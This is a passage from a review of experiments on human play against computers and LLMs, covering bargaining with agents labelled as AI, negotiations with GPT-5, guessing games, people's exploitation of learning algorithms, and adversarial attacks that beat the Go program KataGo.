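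Johnson and colleagues also had trained participants bargain with untrained ones. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. Training still moved offers a long way toward the equilibrium when the opponents were people, but not all the way. A trained proposer has good reason to offer more than $1.25 to someone who may not know why that offer is worth accepting.

### Three bargainers, some labelled as AI

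When three players bargain, any two can make a deal and leave the third with nothing, whereas in a two-player game neither can get anything without the other. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested whether people would treat a supposed AI worse in this three-player situation. The 2,234 participants, recruited online in the United States, played ten rounds in groups of three. In each round the group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and an agreement became final when at least two players held the same split for ten seconds.

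All the players were human, but some appeared on their opponents' screens as AI. Players did not know how they were labelled. As in Makovi and colleagues' experiment, any difference between the two groups therefore comes from the label and the reactions it set off.

In groups that included both players presented as AI and players presented as human, the supposed AIs earned £0.73 a round on average, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by the supposed humans. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of this gap to the supposed AIs getting worse terms when they were part of the final agreement, and 29% to their being left out of it more often. Supposed AIs took part in the agreement in 83.5% of rounds and received £0.87 when they did, compared with 88.2% and £1.00 for supposed humans. Even when all three players joined the agreement, the supposed AIs got less.

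The difference appeared in the first proposals. Players presented as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered the supposed human 3.3 points and the supposed AI 2.4. Players who were presented as AI without knowing it made nearly the same distinction, offering 3.2 and 2.6 points. The earnings gap showed no clear sign of closing over ten rounds with the same "AI".

Mixed groups showed a penalty in this game but not in the public goods game, perhaps because a bargainer, unlike a contributor to a public good, can give the machine less without giving the people less. The gap in this experiment was nearly twice as large when humans were the majority (£0.22 a round with one supposed AI and two humans) as when they were the minority (£0.12 with two supposed AIs and one human).

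The gap was £0.15 in groups told that the AI was acting on behalf of a human and £0.16 in groups told that it was acting independently. The results do not quite rule out a modest effect of this description, but they do not support the idea that an AI bargainer does better when it represents a person. In Osaka, too, proposers offered no more when someone might benefit. In both experiments, any extra money for the AI's side had to come out of somebody else's share.

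Anyone who sends an AI to bargain for them would bear this loss. But the experiment measures only the effect of the label, and a real AI bargainer might gain more through its skill than it loses through other people's reactions.

### Free negotiation with an LLM

Most negotiation is less structured than any of these games. People argue, bluff and concede one issue to win another. LLMs can do all of this, so researchers can now study open-ended talks without scripting the machine's side.

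In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an American business school negotiated by chat with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. Each side knew only its own interests and what it would get if the talks failed. The researchers measured the surplus, which is the value a deal created beyond what the two sides would get without one, and how the sides divided it.

In 68 sessions of an exercise about the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students took 39.7%. The researchers balanced the sessions by who spoke first and how they had set up the model. In half of the sessions, additional software helped GPT-5 track the talks and plan its tactics. GPT-5 took significantly more than the students with or without this software, and the software made no significant difference.

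Students did better in a negotiation over a job offer with several terms. They took 53.8% of the surplus across 40 balanced sessions and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 had the planning software in every session, but the students had just received coaching on trading concessions across issues.

GPT-5's advantage in the property exercise may have come partly from playing the buyer. The students were always the sellers, and no pairs of students negotiated the same sale for comparison. Roles in the job negotiation were random, which makes its roughly even result more reliable. The two exercises also differed in the number of issues, the coaching and the setting (one took place in class and the other was a take-home assignment), and any or all of these could explain the different results. Still, people with a full course of negotiation training did not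 reliably beat the model in either exercise.

How people and models communicate may also affect who gains. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang, *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), in which people playing retailers bargained with LLM suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. In most conditions, the results resembled established benchmarks from bargaining between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the LLM suppliers obtained higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the gains.

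One possible reason is that a retailer facing this risk has a harder calculation to make and can't ask questions or argue for a lower price. However, free conversation does not always protect people. In Zhu and colleagues' property experiment, GPT-5 took the larger share even though the students could write whatever they liked.

There is little evidence that negotiations with an LLM fail unusually often. In the property negotiations, 7 of 89 sessions (8%) ended without a deal, as did 4 of 55 (7%) in the job negotiations, but Zhu and colleagues had no comparable human pairs. In the Osaka game, 11 of 130 rounds between people (8%) ended without agreement, compared with 5 of 520 rounds with GPT-5.4 (1%). This is only weak evidence that the model made agreement easier, because there were few failures and the same students played every round.

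### What comes from simulation

Some studies of bargaining with algorithms use human data but don't have people play against the finished algorithm in the main comparison. In *What can we learn from applying machine learning to bargaining?*, Polanski and Sikora (2025) had people bargain online over how to divide a sum, then used their choices to build a model that predicts the share a person will demand. From this model they made two computer players, an algorithm that mimics humans and an optimiser that plays the best response to the mimic.

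The games between these two algorithms were simulations. They can show how an optimiser would take advantage of people who keep bargaining as they did in the original experiment. Real people might bargain differently once they knew they were facing an optimiser or noticed that it was gaining at their expense. The results are therefore a prediction that still needs to be tested with people.

The same caution applies to experiments that pair LLMs with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes simulated supply-chain talks between LLMs, a design that deliberately excludes human adaptation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and LLMs traded in separate groups. The groups reached similar total gains by different tactics, so we can't infer from the totals what would happen if people traded with LLMs.

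### The machine's manner and how people feel afterwards

A firm that uses an LLM to negotiate can choose how tough to make it. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, tested the effects of this choice in three experiments, two with business undergraduates in a laboratory and one online with professional negotiators. Participants played a supplier, and a custom chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be either competitive or collaborative.

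The competitive chatbot won a larger price discount and better payment terms in less time. But suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were more satisfied with the outcome and were more eager to deal with it again. They also tended to match the competitive chatbot's style, using more insistent and intimidating language. Whether the firm was buying something easy to replace or hard to obtain elsewhere made no significant difference.

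Herold and colleagues found that toughness brings a better deal and a less willing partner, but they compared two chatbots with each other, and people might respond to a tough human buyer in the same way. The wider evidence on how negotiating with AI differs from negotiating with people is mixed, according to *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026). Vaccaro and Curhan leave open whether warmth from an AI earns the same trust as warmth from a person, and whether dominance meets the same resistance. They propose keeping a negotiator's manner the same and varying only whether the other side is human or AI.

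In the Osaka experiment, students who had bargained with GPT-5.4 reported less anger and disappointment at the offers they received than students who had bargained with a person, but they also felt less respected. The possibility of a human beneficiary partly restored the feeling of respect. Fewer of those who faced the AI said they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers, although acceptance rates over all ten rounds were about the same whether students faced the AI or a person. The model's steady offers of 40 may partly explain the milder reactions, since students who bargained with each other received a wider range of offers, including much lower ones.

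People seem to expect less from negotiating with a machine than with a person. In a study of imagined job negotiations by Sondern and colleagues (2025), which Fu and colleagues also describe, participants expected to trust an AI less than a person and to come away less satisfied, even when the AI had a face. The Osaka students expected their talks with GPT-5.4 to be longer, and its offers more generous, than they turned out to be.

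## Whether people reason better against computers

March's conclusion that people play more rationally against computers can mean two things. A player may choose the best reply, which is the move that earns the most given what the opponent does. Or the player may choose the equilibrium move, which is sure to be a best reply only if the opponent also plays the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each move a third of the time, but the best reply to a program that always plays rock is paper. Likewise, the Osaka students' generous offers to GPT-5.4 earned them more than the equilibrium offer would have.

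### When participants know the computer's rule

Someone who does badly against a human opponent may have reasoned poorly or may just have guessed wrong about the other person. Against a computer player whose rule they know, any mistake is their own. Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty*, used such a computer player in a game in which player A can play safe or rely on player B, while B chooses between a helpful and an unhelpful move. One of their four versions had these payoffs:

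| | B is helpful | B is unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| A relies on B | A gets 10, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 4.75 |
| A plays safe | A gets 9.75, B gets 3 | A gets 9.75, B gets 3 |

Being helpful never lowers B's payoff, and it raises it if A relies on B. If A expects B to see this, A should rely on B. But by relying on B, A gains only 0.25 if B is helpful and loses 6.75 if B isn't, so relying on B raises A's average payoff only if B is helpful more than 96% of the time.

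In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, which Hanaki and colleagues cite, B was helpful in 81% of decisions and A relied on B in 49%. At that rate, relying on B earned about 8.65 on average and playing safe earned 9.75, so players who departed from the equilibrium by playing safe made the better choice. In a version with more at stake for B and less risk for A, B was helpful in 94% of decisions. Relying on B earned about 9.80 on average and playing safe earned 8.50, but A played safe in 26% of decisions.

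Hanaki and colleagues replaced player B with a computer in some sessions and told participants, partly in bold type, that it would make the helpful move in every round. Relying on it was therefore certain to earn 10. Many participants still played safe, so uncertainty about the other player explains only part of why people play safe with each other. Some may not have cared about earning 0.25 less, but in two of the four versions playing safe earned 1.50 less.

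Participants with higher scores on Raven's test, which measures reasoning with visual patterns, responded more to whether their opponent was a person or the predictable computer. One possible reason is that some people never consider the opponent's position. Hanaki and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which some players didn't look at the other side's payoffs, and someone who ignores those payoffs gains little from being told what the other side will do. If so, a predictable machine would mainly improve the choices of people who were already thinking about their opponent.

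### When uncertainty about others matters

Uncertainty about other players can have much larger effects than in this game. Fehr and Tyran (2004), in *Money Illusion and Coordination Failure*, studied money illusion, the tendency to judge sums of money at face value without allowing for prices. Participants played 30 rounds of a game in which each member of a group set a price from 1 to 30. The game had three equilibria:

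| Price everyone charges | Real payoff | Nominal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 112 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 27 | 21 | 567 |

Participants were paid according to their real payoffs. Some groups saw these directly, and nearly all of their members soon settled on a price of 4, the best equilibrium. Other groups saw nominal payoffs, which they had to divide by the average price the other members charged to get their real payoffs. None of their members played the best equilibrium, and most ended up at the equilibrium price of 27. On average, they earned almost 50% less in real terms than the groups that saw real payoffs. Real payoffs at the two equilibria differ by only a quarter, so much of the loss must have come from rounds in which the group had not yet settled on a price.

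Fehr and Tyran then had each participant play with computers that always made the best reply, and showed them how the computers would respond to every price. Many of those who saw nominal payoffs still chose badly in the first half of the experiment, but by the end most had found the best price. People could therefore learn not to be misled by the nominal figures. The human groups kept charging about 27 because anyone who expected the others to charge 27 did best by charging about the same.

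Besides removing uncertainty, the computers adjusted to the participant's price, so one person could bring the whole group to the best equilibrium. No member of a human group could do that in a single round. If participants had known that the computers would always charge 27, they would also have faced no uncertainty, but their best reply would have been 27. The experiment shows that the persistent loss did not come from an inability to calculate, but it can't separate the effects of certainty and control on the improvement.

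Individual mistakes mattered more in a market with only one equilibrium. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Fehr and Tyran examined how quickly sellers cut their prices after a shock that should have lowered all prices. Sellers who saw nominal payoffs adjusted slowly, largely because they expected others to be slow. Hanaki and colleagues attribute about half of the delay to individual errors and half to strategic uncertainty.

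Uncertainty can also prevent cooperation that would benefit everyone. March describes an experiment by Duffy and Xie (2016) on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly matched players. Their theory predicts, surprisingly, that cooperation is easier to sustain in larger populations, because one defection can spread until everybody defects. The prediction held when one person played with computers, but the evidence for it weakened considerably as people replaced some of the computers. Closer agreement with the theory meant more cooperation here, so people being greedier with machines can't explain this result.

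Auctions are the main exception. Walker and colleagues found in 1987 that people bid much the same against computers that play the equilibrium as against other people. This is unsurprising when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, because bidding one's own valuation is then best whatever the others do. When winners pay their own bids, the best bid depends on rivals' strategies, so the result suggests that bidders depart from equilibrium for reasons other than how they expect rivals to bid, such as risk aversion or difficulty in calculating the best bid.

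### A machine that plays a mixed equilibrium

In some games, players must randomise in equilibrium. If a computer does this perfectly, its opponent has no reason to randomise too. This game from *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) is an example. The column player loses whatever the row player wins.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays left | Row wins 1 | 0 |
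| Row plays right | 0 | Row wins 2 |

If a computer in the column role plays left with probability q, the row player wins an average of q tokens per round by playing left and 2(1 − q) by playing right. These are equal when q is two-thirds, the equilibrium value. The row player then wins an average of two-thirds of a token per round by always playing left, always playing right or mixing the two in any proportion.

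The equilibrium also has the row player choose left two-thirds of the time, but only because the column player could exploit any other proportion. A computer that never changes its strategy won't do that. Every strategy is therefore a best reply to it, and a person who ignores the equilibrium loses nothing on average.

Shachat and colleagues tested whether people would play the equilibrium anyway. They had 60 undergraduates play 200 rounds, half of them in this game and half in another. Pairs of students played each other for the first 23 rounds. After that, without being told, each student played against a computer that followed the equilibrium strategy.

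For the last 100 rounds, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that a student played left two-thirds of the time for 6 of the 15 row players and 14 of the 15 column players. The hypothesis that a student played left half of the time fit somewhat better, with 8 and 7 rejections. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of how students switched between strategies. It implied that in the long run students would mix the two moves equally more than 50% of the time, keep playing a single move over 30% of the time, and follow the equilibrium less than 17% of the time.

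The second game gave each player a safe move that always earned 1 token and a risky move that earned either 2 or nothing. In equilibrium, both players choose the risky move half of the time. Nearly all the column players chose it less often than that. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium, both moves earned 1 token on average, so these players lost nothing by playing safe, and they were protected if the opponent stopped playing the equilibrium.

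The students believed they were still playing one another, so these results show how people respond to equilibrium play, not how they respond to a machine. But Shachat and colleagues cite three experiments from the 1960s and early 1970s in which participants knew they faced a computer, though not its strategy, and those participants did not play the equilibrium either. Games in which the machine plays the equilibrium are a poor test of whether people reason better against machines. A more informative test is whether people notice and exploit a machine's departures from equilibrium, which they often do.

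### Guessing numbers against LLMs

People playing against an LLM aren't told its strategy in advance, so they have to form a belief about how it reasons. Economists often study such beliefs with a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed about 67, so nobody should choose a higher number. If nobody does, it can't exceed about 44, and so on down to the equilibrium, where everyone chooses zero.

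With two players, zero is the safest choice whatever the opponent does. The target, two-thirds of the average, is always below the midpoint between two different numbers, so the lower number wins. With three players, zero loses if the others choose 20 and 40, because the target is about 13 and 20 is closer to it. The best choice therefore depends on what the others are likely to do.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played the three-player version for £3, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the LLMs. Half of the participants chose a lower number against the LLMs, by an average of 18 points, while 38% chose a higher one, by an average of 7. The number of participants choosing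 zero rose from 3 to 11, which accounted for much of the change in the average.

The order of the games may have contributed, because everyone played the human version first and could have worked out more of the logic before they faced the LLMs. In one of the four sessions, the human version was the very first game. Without that session, the gap in average choices falls to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The share choosing zero still rises from 6% to 17%, but with a p-value of 0.066. The instructions also called the LLMs "advanced", which may have encouraged participants to expect sophisticated play.

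Barak and Costa-Gomes asked participants afterwards to explain their choices. Six of the 11 who chose zero said the LLMs could reason their way to zero or would know similar problems. Four expected the LLMs to cooperate by choosing zero so that all three players could share the prize, and one expected the LLMs to cooperate at least with each other. The players would split the prize if they all chose the same number, but zero is the only such number where no player can gain by changing their own choice. So even the players who mentioned cooperation seem to have understood the equilibrium.

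Both models chose 50. Any lower number, including zero, wins against two opponents who choose 50, so the participants who chose zero won even though they were wrong about how the LLMs would play. Zero was both the equilibrium choice and a best reply, but against these two models, someone who chose 49 without much thought would have done just as well.

Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that participants with high strategic ability, identified partly by whether they chose zero in a two-player game, were more likely to choose zero against the LLMs. The evidence for this difference is weak. Its p-value is also 0.066, and the paper gives the size of the high-ability group as 12 people (16.7% of the sample) in one place and 17 in another.

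### How LLMs play the guessing game

Whether it makes sense to expect zero depends on the model. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five LLMs from 2024 and 2025 the rules of earlier experiments with people, along with a description of their opponents. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 situations. In these, the target was two-thirds of the average:

| Players and opponents | People's average choice | Range of the five models' averages |
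|---|---|---|
| 18 players, students from various faculties | 36.7 | 2.8 to 22.2 |
| 18 players, economics students | 29.3 | 15.9 to 26.1 |
| 18 players, game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 0.7 to 21.6 |
| Two players, economics students | 35.6 | 18.7 to 26.0 |
| Two players, academic conference audience | 21.7 | 0.9 to 19.5 |

The models usually chose lower numbers than people did, and even lower ones against more expert opponents. Adjusting to opponents' expertise makes sense with 18 players but is unnecessary with two, where zero is best against anyone. The prompt may have discouraged the models from choosing zero, because it told them that they had the same skills and knowledge as their opponents. A model playing the part of a first-year student might avoid zero even if it could work out that zero was best.

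The models differed widely. In a three-player game with a target of 0.7 times the average, Llama 4 Maverick chose 0.02 on average and GPT-4o mini chose 29.78. Someone who expects all LLMs to play alike will therefore misjudge some of them badly. Newer models may also be stronger strategists. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* reports that frontier models can show deeper strategic behaviour than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors against predictable opponents.

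### Whether it matters that the opponent is a machine

People might reason differently with a computer because it isn't human or because they expect it to reason correctly. Renou and Bayer (2024), in *Interacting with Man or Machine*, separated these explanations. They had people solve a reasoning task with either another person or an AI, and varied how many steps of reasoning the task took. People did much better with a human partner on simple problems but much better with the AI on difficult ones. Further experiments with human experts as partners showed that the differences came from knowing that the partner reasoned correctly rather than from the partner being a machine.

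An old puzzle shows why a reliable partner helps with difficult problems. Two people each wear a red or white hat and can see only the other's. They know that at least one hat is red. Someone who sees a white hat knows immediately that their own is red. Someone who sees a red hat has to wait, and can conclude that their own is red if the other person doesn't speak up. That conclusion is safe only if the other person, on seeing a white hat, would have worked out that their own was red.

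People did worse on simple problems when they knew their partner was reliable, which is harder to explain. They may have looked for a cleverer answer than the problem needed. The result contradicts any general claim that people think more clearly with machines.

The opponent's expected ability also seems to matter in games between people. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment in which people chose lower numbers in the guessing game against graduate students than against undergraduates. People may choose numbers closer to zero against LLMs for the same reason, because they consider LLMs capable.

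The evidence that people expect LLMs to be cooperative is much weaker. It comes from five people who explained their choices to Barak and Costa-Gomes afterwards and were not paid for accuracy. Participants in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a person would. Paying participants to predict the LLMs' numbers before choosing their own would test both beliefs better.

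People sometimes adjust little to LLM opponents. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), 222 people entered tournaments of a game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and the one who wins more states wins the match. The first tournament included only people's strategies, the second added a few from LLMs, and in the third half of the strategies came from LLMs. Participants could enter a different strategy each time, but their strategies changed little, and people took the top ten places in all three tournaments.

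Participants probably lost little by keeping the same strategy. About half of the human entries in each tournament concentrated on five states, and this approach did well whether or not LLMs took part. The prizes were also small, mainly signed books, and all entries were due at the same time, so participants could not learn from one tournament before entering the next.

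## How people exploit predictable and learning algorithms

A person can't gain by outguessing a program that plays the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but can gain by outguessing one that favours one move. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) describes a 1972 experiment by Fox in which each person played this game 200 times against a computer. The numbers are the person's winnings and the computer's losses.

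| | Computer plays left | Computer plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Person plays up | 6 | −5 |
| Person plays down | −2 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the computer plays left about 43% of the time, and the person loses an average of 0.29 a round whichever move they choose. Fox's computer played left 60% of the time. Playing up therefore earned an average of 1.6 a round (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 5), while playing down lost 0.8, so the best reply was to play up every time. Someone who followed the equilibrium and played up only 21% of the time would still have lost an average of 0.29 a round.

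Fox didn't tell participants the computer's strategy. They chose up slightly more than half the time at first and eventually about 75% of the time. At that rate they earned about 1.0 a round, so they had found the weakness but were not fully exploiting it.

People tend to miss smaller biases. In a 2004 experiment, Shachat and Swarthout varied how often a computer played left in a game where its equilibrium strategy was to play left two-thirds of the time. People began moving towards the best reply only when the computer's strategy differed from equilibrium by more than 15%. They lost little by missing smaller biases. If the computer played left 80% of the time, for example, the best reply earned only 0.13 tokens a round more than equilibrium play.

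### Two learning rules and how to mislead them

A learning program may have no fixed bias, but a person can sometimes create one. Suppose a person and a program each choose heads or tails. The program wins a point from the person if the choices match and loses one to the person if they differ. It uses fictitious play, which means it chooses the best reply to the frequencies of its opponent's past choices. In this game, it chooses whichever side the person has played more often, and picks at random when the counts are equal.

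| Round | Person's past heads and tails | Program plays | Person plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Either | Heads | Either |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | Heads | Tails | Person |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Either | Heads | Either |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | Heads | Tails | Person |

By alternating, the person breaks even on average in odd rounds and wins every even round. Playing heads in round 1, for example, leads the program to make a losing move in round 2.

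A program that uses reinforcement learning is more likely to repeat moves that have won. Suppose a program wins a round when its choice of heads or tails matches the person's. It gives each move a score of 1, adds 1 to a move's score whenever that move wins, and chooses between them in proportion to their scores. If the person plays heads until the program has won three times, heads has a score of 4 and tails still has 1, so the program plays heads 80% of the time. The person then plays tails until the program has won three more times, which makes the scores equal again. On average, the person loses just over 1 point in the first phase, which lasts about five rounds. The person gains just over 4 points in the second, which lasts about ten rounds, because the program is slow to abandon a move that used to win.

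Economists call it strategic teaching when a player chooses moves to influence what a learning opponent will do later, even if those moves earn less now.

### People against five learning programs

*Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people would exploit an algorithm in an oligopoly game. A person and a program each ran a firm and chose how much to produce. The price was 109 minus the total quantity, but never below zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. A firm that produced x while its rival produced y therefore earned (108 − x − y)x, unless the price had reached zero. Its best reply to y was (108 − y)/2. In equilibrium, each firm produced 36 and earned 1,296 a round.

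In 2003 and 2004, 681 people played 40 rounds each. Fifty played for money in a laboratory in Bonn, and the rest played online for a place on a high-score list. The researchers told players that the other firm was a computer using a fixed algorithm, but not which one. They added random errors to every algorithm except reinforcement learning, which already involved chance.

| Program | How it chose its quantity | Average quantities online (person, program) | Average quantities in the laboratory (person, program) |
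|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Best reply to the person's last quantity | 52.0, 27.8 | 48.7, 29.3 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to all the person's past quantities | 46.1, 31.9 | 41.3, 33.8 |
| Trial and error | Kept moving in one direction while profit rose, otherwise reversed | 49.0, 32.1 | 38.5, 35.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured quantities that had paid, and those close to them | 47.5, 35.7 | 42.8, 37.6 |
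| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | 46.4, 48.4 | 40.3, 45.4 |

Both firms make the same profit on each unit, so the firm that sells more earns more unless the price falls below cost. On average, people earned more than every program except the imitator.

People who earned more than the program did not always earn much. First-time players averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 against the best-reply, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs. They earned less against the reinforcement-learning program, and less than half as much against the imitator as against the first three. Of the four programs that people out-earned, fictitious play earned the most, and its profits settled just above 1,000. Repeat players averaged more than 1,296 against best reply and fictitious play, but most of them were online volunteers who had chosen to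 come back.

A person could easily get the best-reply program to cut its production. Someone who raised production from 36 to 54 while the program still produced 36 earned 972 that round, 324 less than in equilibrium. The program then cut its production to 27, and the person earned 1,458 in every later round, 162 more than in equilibrium. Two such rounds repaid the initial loss. Fictitious play adjusted more slowly because it replied to the person's average production over all past rounds. After ten rounds at 36 and ten at 54, that average would be 45, and the program would still produce about 32.

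One participant found something better than producing 54 every time, and repeated a cycle of about 108, 70, 54 and 42 units against the best-reply program. Without the program's random errors, the cycle works like this:

| Person produces | Program produces, in reply to the previous round | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

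The participant flooded the market in the first round, which drove the program out in the second. The participant took a small loss, then made large profits for three rounds while the program recovered. The participant earned an average of 1,520 a round, and the best possible cycle earns 1,522. The participant commented "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

Nine of the ten players with the highest profits played against the reinforcement learning program. The best player averaged a profit of 2,117 a round, but mainly through luck, because the program had settled on producing only about 10 units.

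People who produced large quantities may have been teaching the program, but some may simply have liked large quantities. To test this, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who knew the program's next quantity and chose the most profitable response for that round, ignoring any effect on later rounds. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against the programs that used best reply, trial and error, and reinforcement learning. They could only have done so by influencing what the program did next, though not necessarily on purpose.

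People exploited the programs less when their pay depended on their results. In a follow-up, laboratory participants who got a flat €10 produced about as much as online players, while those paid by results produced less, though still about 17% more than the equilibrium quantity. In an earlier, slightly different experiment, people playing each other produced about 9% less than equilibrium.

### Why the imitator was hard to exploit

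Suppose a person tries to lead the imitator by producing 54 while it produces 36. The person earns 972 and the imitator 648, so the imitator copies the person and produces 54 in the next round. If the person stays at 54, neither firm earns anything. The person's best reply is now 27, which earns the person 729 and gives the imitator the 1,458 that the person had hoped to earn as leader.

People can't easily bring the imitator's production back down. If they produce less than 54, the imitator earns more than they do and keeps its quantity. If they produce more, the price falls below cost and they lose more than the imitator, which again keeps its quantity. Only the imitator's random errors can lower its production, and if an error takes it below their quantity while both are making a profit, it copies them and goes back up.

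Some people seem to have learned to start cautiously against the imitator. Among repeat players, 16% produced no more than 30 units in each of the first five rounds, compared with only 1% of first-time players. Even the most successful first-time player earned less than the equilibrium profit, so the imitator's rule protected it from exploitation. But the rule was not a good way to run a firm, because the imitator's own profits also fell over the 40 rounds.

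### Learning programs that respond too weakly

A learning program can also exploit a person's mistakes if it responds to them strongly enough. Shachat and Swarthout tested this with the same two games as *Man versus Nash*. One program used reinforcement learning, and the other used experience-weighted attraction, which also takes into account what the moves it did not play would have earned. They fitted both programs' settings to earlier play between people. As in *Man versus Nash*, the 84 participants played one another for 23 rounds and then played a program without being told of the switch.

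The programs were good at detecting their opponents' weaknesses but adjusted too little to profit from them. In four of the six combinations of game, role and learning rule, the program shifted its mix of moves toward the best reply, closely following its opponent's departures from equilibrium. But when one person played the safe move every time, the program made the best reply only about 70% of the time. The programs never earned significantly more than people had in the same role, and in two of the six combinations they earned significantly less.

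One of these two cases came from the zero-sum game, with the program as the column player, which loses 1 token if both choose left and 2 if both choose right. If the person plays left 55% of the time instead of the equilibrium two-thirds, the program loses an average of 0.55 tokens a round by playing left and 0.90 by playing right, so it should always play left. But the learning rule mixes the moves equally when they seem equally good, and shifts only gradually towards the better one. If it plays left 58% of the time, it loses about 0.70 a round, more than the 0.67 it would have lost by following the equilibrium without learning.

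People did not exploit these programs either, and usually played much as they did against other people. They may have had less reason to look for a rule because they thought their opponent was human. Much of the programs' play was also random, and how often they chose each move changed only slowly, so there was little to notice.

Other programs were easier to exploit. In a 1967 experiment by Messick, people earned substantially more than the equilibrium payoff against fictitious play, and more still when the program used only the last five rounds. With such a short memory, a few moves are enough to change the program's reply. Coricelli found that, in a game with four possible moves, people beat fictitious play significantly more often than they beat other people, although the figures for play between people came from other experiments.

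Adding a little randomness to learning programs did not generally stop people from exploiting them. In Spiliopoulos's *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games* (2008), programs followed several versions of fictitious play 80% of the time and the equilibrium strategy the rest of the time. Some versions looked for patterns in the person's moves. Shachat and Swarthout report that people could generally exploit these programs and played differently depending on which one they faced.

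### How a person beat superhuman Go programs

The programs in these experiments were simple, but people can also exploit programs that play far better than people do. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations before each move, and it plays better when it searches more.

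In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could see how KataGo's neural network evaluated any position. It first found that KataGo, when playing without search, could end the game too early and lose on points. The researchers blocked this trick and retrained the attacker.

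The new attacker lured KataGo into surrounding a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million steps before each move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

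The attacking program was not good at Go in general, and a novice on the research team beat it. It was trained only to find weaknesses in KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

A person could use the same strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several Go programs.

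People had used KataGo since 2019, many of them to study Go, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The human wins therefore show that a person can learn and apply such a strategy, but not that people are likely to discover one themselves.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was to train KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was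 the cause of the weakness.

| Defence | Search steps before each move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used variations of the ring strategy. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but learning to defend against one did not reliably protect the programs from the next. The defences still helped. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program searched 512 steps before each move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096.

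These win rates come from programs playing each other. A person may find some of the attacks harder to carry out, although Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could reproduce several, including the one against the vision transformer. Their results cover defences up to mid-2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

### What makes a program exploitable

People can exploit a program only if it is at least partly predictable, but predictability alone is not enough. In the oligopoly experiment, the imitator followed one of the simplest rules, yet knowing its next quantity did not help people much because its response to aggressive play hurt them too. The best-reply program was just as simple, but it responded to aggressive play by giving up much of the market.

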